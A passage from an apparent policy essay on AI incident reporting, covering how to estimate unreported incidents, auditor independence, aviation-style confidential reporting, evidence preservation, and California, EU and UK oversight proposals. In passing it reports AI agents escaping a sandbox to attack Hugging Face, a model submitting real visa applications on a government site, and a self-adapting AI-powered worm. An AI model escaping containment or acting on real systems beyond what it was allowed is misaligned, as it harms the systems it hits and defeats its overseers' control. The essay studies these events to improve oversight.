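A country could therefore end up with better information about a smaller share of its mining. But the comparison may overstate the loss, just as leakage can exaggerate the measured effect at power plants. If a covered company gives up a license and a competitor takes it, the study's measure counts the change twice.

*Exporting Pollution* (Ben-David, Jang and colleagues, 2021) examines where nearly 2,000 large listed companies emitted carbon dioxide between 2008 and 2015. Companies based in countries with strict environmental policies did more of their polluting in countries with weaker ones. Strict rules at home seemed to drive this more than lax rules abroad. But these companies still emitted less in total than companies from lenient countries, so moving pollution abroad canceled out only part of the benefit. The study concerns environmental policy in general,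 which usually costs companies much more than a duty to disclose, and its data come from a voluntary survey that heavy polluters could decline to answer.

A rule can also have gaps in time. The US government measures particle pollution at many sites only once every six days, on a schedule it publishes in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to compare monitored and unmonitored days, and found that the air was about 1.6 percent cleaner on monitored days. Local governments also issued more air quality warnings on those days, which suggests that officials contributed to the difference.

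The average effect is small. If ground-level readings followed the same pattern, a city's official average would be about 1.3 percent too low. But Zou found that the effect was stronger when pollution was high and a city risked breaking federal limits, which is when accurate readings matter most. The study is also persuasive because the satellites didn't depend on the monitoring schedule, and most of the AI record has no such second source.

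Applying these results to AI is an inference, and the laws differ in how easy they are to avoid. A developer couldn't avoid SB 53 by moving a test from San Francisco to Singapore, because the law doesn't depend on where the test takes place. The EU's rules are easier to avoid because they depend on whether a product is on the EU market. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would withhold its next models that could handle both images and text from the EU because of the unpredictable regulatory environment there. Incident reporting was probably a small part of that decision at most, but when a company keeps a product out of the EU, European regulators have much less basis for requiring reports about what the product does elsewhere.

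Rauter's result suggests another possibility, in which no company moves but business shifts to suppliers that don't have to report. If a ministry in Nairobi is choosing between two AI suppliers, and only one has to report its failures to a foreign regulator, the other may be able to offer a lower price or more discretion. If the other wins the contract, the reporting company's record would look better partly because it had less business in places where things go wrong. There is no evidence yet that this is happening with AI.

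### How many reports are missing?

An analyst who knows how many people are outside a reporting law can estimate how many reports are missing, but only by making an assumption about those people. Suppose a chatbot has 200 million users and a reporting law covers 40 million of them (the figures are invented). In one year, the company files 80 reports about the covered users and none about the other 160 million, because no law requires it to.

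The covered users produce 80 / 40 = 2 reports per million. If the uncovered users would produce reports at *k* times that rate, then:

missing reports = 160 million × 2 per million × *k* = 320 × *k*

The official record doesn't contain *k*, so the analyst has to try several values.

| Rate among uncovered users | Missing reports | Total | Share of the total on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 160 | 240 | 33% |
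| The same | 320 | 400 | 20% |
| Three times | 960 | 1,040 | 8% |

Each row is plausible. The rate outside the covered countries could be lower if people there mostly ask the chatbot for help with homework, while businesses in the covered countries let it run software. It could be higher if the safeguards work badly in languages the company rarely tests, or if people use the chatbot because they can't afford a doctor.

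More of the same data won't show which row of the table is right. If reports arrive at random, an expected count of about 80 would usually vary between about 62 and 98 from year to year. If the rate is the same among uncovered users, that puts the missing reports between about 250 and 390. The table's range, from 160 to 960, is much wider. Ten more years of perfect records about the 40 million covered users would narrow the range due to random variation but leave the table's range unchanged.

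The true number could also fall outside the table. If uncovered users hold a quarter as many conversations as covered users do, and each conversation is equally risky, then *k* is 0.25 and only 80 reports are missing. An analyst could correct for this with conversation counts for each country, but companies don't have to publish them.

The number of missing reports doesn't measure the missing harm either, because *k* depends on both how often people are harmed and how often the company notices. Suppose uncovered users are harmed twice as often as covered users, but the company's monitoring catches half as large a share of that harm. The two differences cancel out, so *k* is 1 and the analyst correctly estimates 320 missing reports. If every government then adopted the same reporting law, those 320 reports would arrive, and the two groups would look equally safe.

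## How can missing and distorted reports be detected and corrected?

A second source can help an analyst determine how much harm goes unrecorded, which more reports about the same users can't do. ProPublica found Boeing's chromium error by comparing a federal figure with a state one. When two sources list individual incidents, an analyst can also estimate how many incidents appear in neither.

### Estimating from two lists

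The method, capture-recapture, comes from wildlife biology. To count the fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them and throws them back, then catches a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

Suppose a regulator holds reports of 60 AI incidents, the press covered 40, and 12 appear in both lists. The press therefore found 12 of the regulator's 60, or 20 percent. If it also found 20 percent of all the other incidents, then its 40 stories imply a total of 200:

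estimated total = 60 × 40 / 12 = 200

The two lists contain 88 different incidents, so about 112 are on neither. Because only 12 incidents appear on both lists, chance alone makes this estimate rough. A standard approximation gives a 95 percent range of about 120 to 265 for the total number of incidents.

The formula assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second list. This is probably false for AI, because dramatic failures attract journalists and companies are also more likely to notice and report them. In the invented example below, the regulator and the press each learn of half of the newsworthy incidents, but the regulator learns of only 10 percent of the obscure ones and the press only 5 percent.

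| Kind of incident | True number | Regulator's list | Press list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsworthy | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Obscure | 400 | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 440 | 60 | 40 | 12 |

An analyst who sees only the totals will again estimate 200 incidents, less than half of the true 440. Because ten of the 12 shared incidents are newsworthy, the press seems to cover 20 percent of all incidents when it covers 9 percent.

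An analyst who can sort the incidents by newsworthiness can apply the formula to each row and get the right answers, 40 and 400. But the second figure depends on just two shared incidents. It would be 267 with three and 800 with one.

News coverage can also cause reports directly. Under the federal crash-reporting order, a news story counts as notice of a crash, so a manufacturer may file a report in response. This increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If companies instead mostly report internal incidents that journalists never hear about, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high.

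No version of the formula can count harms that neither the regulator nor the press can detect. Suppose another 5,000 people follow slightly bad medical advice from a chatbot and never connect it with their illness. The regulator would still have 60 incidents and the press 40, so the estimate would still be 200.

Someone also has to match the two lists. Outsiders won't be able to do this with California's yearly summary, because the state will anonymize and aggregate the reports in it. But Cal OES holds the original reports, so it could match them with news stories and publish only the estimate. This would take some staff time but wouldn't reveal any company's secrets. The state would get a rough check on how many incidents companies fail to detect or file, though the estimate would probably be too low.

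### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Someone has to check a company's records to find out whether it is telling the truth, because an estimate of the total can't show this. The best evidence on how to arrange such checks comes from factories in India.

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire outside auditors, who measure pollution and send the results to the state regulator. Because each factory chose and paid its own auditor, an auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the client.

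Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement at 473 factories over two years. They randomly chose about half of the factories for these changes:

- A random draw decided which auditor each factory got.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- A separate team returned to some of the factories and repeated the measurements, which the economists called back-checks.
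- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit on particle pollution, but back-checks found that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, much as lead readings in American water systems clustered at the federal threshold. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80 percent less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. The factories they audited also reduced pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

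This is much stronger evidence than most research on disclosure, because the economists assigned factories at random and measured the pollution independently. But the factories got the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Gujarat's regulator can also shut down factories, which gave owners a reason to clean up once the regulator had accurate readings. California has no such power over AI developers. Applying any of this to AI is an inference, but the gain in honesty seems more likely to carry over than the fall in pollution.

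Checking more often isn't enough by itself. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same economists found that roughly doubling inspections at randomly chosen Gujarat factories barely reduced pollution. Inspectors using their own judgment were already targeting the worst polluters, so the extra visits mostly went to plants that polluted less.

Audits of AI developers resemble Gujarat's old arrangement. Even in Illinois, the developer will hire its own auditor. METR's investigators needed an invitation from OpenAI, and concern about discouraging future ones affected some of their drafting. Auditors assigned by the state wouldn't need an invitation.

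In an AI back-check, an inspector could reread a random sample of the alerts that a company had dismissed. Suppose a developer dismissed 500 alerts in a year and should have reported ten of them. An inspector who rereads 50 at random has about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten. If reporting would cost the developer $500,000 and the fine for getting caught is $1 million, reporting is cheaper than the expected fine of $650,000. In the reporting model, back-checks raise the share of qualifying incidents that companies file and make the definition harder to misapply, but they don't catch incidents that never set off an alert.

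Audits would mainly require expert time, and the strongest objection to them concerns trade secrets. A randomly assigned auditor might spend one year inside Anthropic and the next inside OpenAI, learning how both train their models. The state could ban auditors from working for a developer for a few years afterward, but that would shrink an already small pool of experts, who change jobs often. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, has one author or adviser now working at Cal OES, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI.

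### Confidential reports in aviation

Auditors can find what a company has written down, but sometimes only one or two employees know about a near miss. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when it was safe to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots didn't get the warning.

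The US Federal Aviation Administration started a scheme for reporting near misses in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the scheme and ran it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes their names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA also agrees not to fine people or suspend their licenses for an inadvertent violation if they reported it within ten days and have had no other violation in the past five years, though it can still record the violation. Neither protection applies to crimes or accidents. These protections give people a selfish reason to report their own mistakes, and they have filed more than two million reports.

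Nobody can calculate the rate of near misses from these reports, because nobody knows what share of them people report. Suppose there are 1,000 near misses one year and crews report 30 percent of them, or 300. The next year there are 800, but a publicity campaign raises the share to 60 percent, so NASA gets 480 reports. Reports have risen by 60 percent while near misses have fallen by 20 percent. American aviation has excellent data on the number of flights, but that can't make up for an incomplete count of incidents. The reports give at best a minimum count, and NASA itself warns against using them to infer how common a problem is.

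GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends requiring AI developers to report near misses, including those during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends testing safe harbors, which are promises not to punish a company that meets certain conditions, to encourage early and candid reports. Requiring near-miss reports would make a larger share of events reportable, and safe harbors would increase the share of reportable events that companies report.

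A safe harbor could also protect a negligent company. If one had applied in July, OpenAI might now be citing it against California's lawsuit. Lawmakers could copy the narrower aviation scheme, which protects individuals, and only for honest mistakes. An AI version could protect an engineer who reports leaving a test environment connected to the internet, and still let the owners of any hacked systems sue the company.

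### What should a report contain?

Arnold and Llerena argue that a short description of the July attack would leave questions open, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long the breach went undetected, and whether the company had seen similar incidents before. OpenAI later answered some of these voluntarily. The other state laws require about as little as California's does, so Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to set requirements for reports and investigate further.

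More detail would let an agency check whether companies were applying the definition consistently, and match reports with news stories when estimating the total number of incidents. But it wouldn't increase the number of reports, and employees would have to fill in forms during an emergency.

According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's template reduces this problem by asking for a likely cause first and the definitive one in a final report. The framework from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, asks for much more about causes at the start. Both approaches need clear terms. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Commission doesn't define an incident's "end date", which could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

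Investigators also can't examine evidence that developers have deleted. Before the July attack, for example, OpenAI's staff accidentally erased the agents' first message board. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that the state laws don't specify what evidence developers must keep. GovAI wants the law to list the data that developers must preserve.

Ezell and colleagues suggest three kinds of information: logs of the agent's activity, system documentation and access, and details of the tools the agent used. They separate what a company should report from what it should keep for investigators who ask for it. This partly answers the security objection, because a small state office wouldn't have to store detailed instructions for breaking into AI companies.

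Keeping an agent's logs for longer increases the risk to users' privacy, because the logs can contain emails, medical questions and passwords that thieves could steal. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that organizations had pseudonymized. A developer could keep full logs only for conversations that set off an alert and delete the rest after a few weeks. But if a doctor worked out a year later that a chatbot's advice had caused a patient's illness, there would be no record of that advice unless the conversation had set off an alert.

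Usage figures raise fewer privacy concerns, because an agency needs only totals. They don't change any of the shares in the reporting model, but the agency can use them to turn a count into a rate. Companies already track usage to bill their customers, so collecting the figures would cost little. Developers could reasonably object that competitors would learn which products were growing, but the agency could keep exact figures confidential and publish only rates or broad ranges.

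Choosing a unit is harder. A mile is roughly the same thing for every car on a given road, but a "conversation" might be a homework question or an agent working alone for six hours. A useful report would separate chatbots from agents and give the number of test runs. Outsiders would need that number to interpret the 80 or so incidents in California's complaint.

### Reports from users and employees

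Companies' automated monitors miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. The share may differ for harm to users, but it suggests that a channel for public reports could substantially improve detection.

Such a channel can also cover systems that the law does not. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue for independent incident reporting that includes open models and agents. They describe how University of Toronto researchers showed in June that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to another, and that the worm adapted its strategy as it spread. If criminals used such a worm, frontier developers might not know about it, and the first reports would have to come from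 victims.

California already accepts reports from the public, but Cal OES doesn't have to review them. Reviewing them would require staff to sort through complaints from people who were mistaken, angry or working for a competitor, and AI makes it easy to write thousands of plausible complaints. Quality may not keep up as the number of reports grows, as happened with Amazon's million nearly useless reports.

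Victims may also not know whose AI harmed them. Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had attacked it, but OpenAI did not reveal that the agents were its own until five days after Hugging Face announced the breach. GovAI recommends more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions. An identifier that traced every agent to its developer would make public reports more useful, but it could also help companies and governments track what people do with their agents.

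*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), recommends safe harbors so that outside researchers can evaluate models with less fear of a lawsuit or a suspended account. The report, which shaped SB 53, also recommends clear protection for whistleblowers.

Sources disagree about how well SB 53 protects whistleblowers. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, considers the protection relatively good and improving it a low priority. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

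Winshell's criticism is more persuasive for incidents like the one in July. The law's special protection applies to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who repaired a crashed server and found agents' messages on it might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report illegal conduct, but keeping quiet about an incident that doesn't meet the reporting threshold may be legal.

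Lawmakers could protect all staff and contractors who report a serious near miss to the government. This would mainly raise the share of incidents that get reported, because a manager who knows that any of 50 colleagues could safely report a failure has less to gain from hiding it. The protection would cost the state little. The best objection is that a disgruntled employee could expose trade secrets, which is a good reason to protect confidential reports to an agency more strongly than leaks to the press.

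### California's plans for outside verification

According to the California Assembly, an early version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but its sponsors dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws that create a system for auditing AI but don't require anyone to use it.

SB 813 lets the state approve "independent verification organizations" to assess AI models for safety risks. A developer that volunteers for an assessment gets some legal benefit. Moses explains that if someone later sues over harm from the developer's AI, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability. The other law, AB 1405, creates a registry for AI auditors, with standards for independence and reporting that apply from 2029. A 2025 California Senate analysis describes a ban on retaliation against auditors' employees who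 report that their firm is breaking the rules.

Voluntary audits will produce a selection effect because developers that expect to do well have the most reason to volunteer. Employers with fair hiring software may have had the same incentive in New York City. If 90 percent of the audits under SB 813 were favorable, readers could infer little about developers that never asked for one.

Newsom addressed this in State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on September 18. The order set a deadline of May 1, 2027 for the criteria for verification organizations. It also asked the Government Operations Agency to study whether the state should:

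- place verification organizations inside large developers' labs for periodic audits
- require independent verification of safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- require a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing outside checks that it works
- expand the definition of a critical safety incident to cover recent loss-of-control incidents

None of the four items addresses who would choose and pay the verification organizations, although that was central to the Gujarat experiment. An organization that worked inside a lab for years and depended on it for income could become reluctant to criticize it.

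In a report published on November 10, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want to keep SB 53's basic approach but argue that California needs to strengthen the system for evaluating models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also ask the state to decide how to sort incident reports by urgency, which would matter more if a broader definition brought in many more reports.

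The state's own recommendations came eight days later and go further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a system in which the state, rather than companies, would set baseline safety standards. Independent organizations would test models during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incidents and have verified plans for shutting down their models. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency, and it could also limit the use of AI to design its successors.

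Outside testing during training would help most with detection, because testers could find problems that the company had missed or never looked for. It would also create the greatest security risk of these remedies, because people with access to unreleased models and the company's defenses could leak them or become targets for spies. Having testers work on the company's own computers and take no model weights away would reduce that risk but not eliminate it.

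The broader definition would make California's figures rise sharply, since it could include incidents like the 80 or so in the state's complaint against OpenAI. If lawmakers adopt a new definition, Cal OES could count incidents under both the old and new definitions for a year or two so that readers can distinguish the effect of the new rule from any change in safety.

None of this is law yet. Newsom leaves office in January, so the legislature and his successor, Xavier Becerra, will decide. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January and that a faster start generally needs a two-thirds vote. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would therefore take effect in 2028.

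Britain has similar gaps. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies a lack of powers to access models and gaps in independent verification, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Access powers would have mattered when Anthropic reportedly declined to give Britain's AI Security Institute early access to Mythos 5.1.

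### Sharing reports between governments

If California, New York and Brussels each receive different reports, each may mistake part of a pattern for an isolated incident. Sharing reports gives each government a fuller record and lets agencies notice when a company has told one of them about an incident but not another, though it doesn't make companies report anything new. OpenAI, for example, notified EU authorities about the July attack, according to GovAI, while California decided that the company didn't have to report it there.

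Arnold and Llerena criticize some state laws for restricting the sharing of companies' assessments of internal use, which may contain national security information that a state office lacks the expertise or authority to act on. The federal government has started to build its own reporting channel. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a model that Anthropic was testing filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. In October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it assigned a Defense Department official to design a process. A White House statement is easier to ignore than a statute with fines, so it is unclear how much the federal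 channel will add to the state reports.

Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act is the main legal route for sharing confidential information between countries. It lets the Commission and member states exchange such information with regulators outside the EU with which they have an agreement guaranteeing adequate confidentiality. A US federal agency could sign such an agreement, but it is less clear whether a state office such as Cal OES counts as a foreign country's regulator.

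Setting up secure systems and agreements would cost money, though Arnold and Llerena argue that companies incur most of a report's expense earlier, when they produce the information. The strongest objection is that each extra copy of a report could leak, and companies might write vaguer reports if they expected several governments to read them. Agencies could reduce both risks by sharing a summary first, then giving the technical details only to governments that could act on them.

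If Kenya signed an agreement, the Commission could also use Article 78(5) to tell its government about a patient in Nairobi whom a chatbot had harmed. But the developer's initial report doesn't have to name the country where the harm occurred, so the Commission might not know which government to tell.
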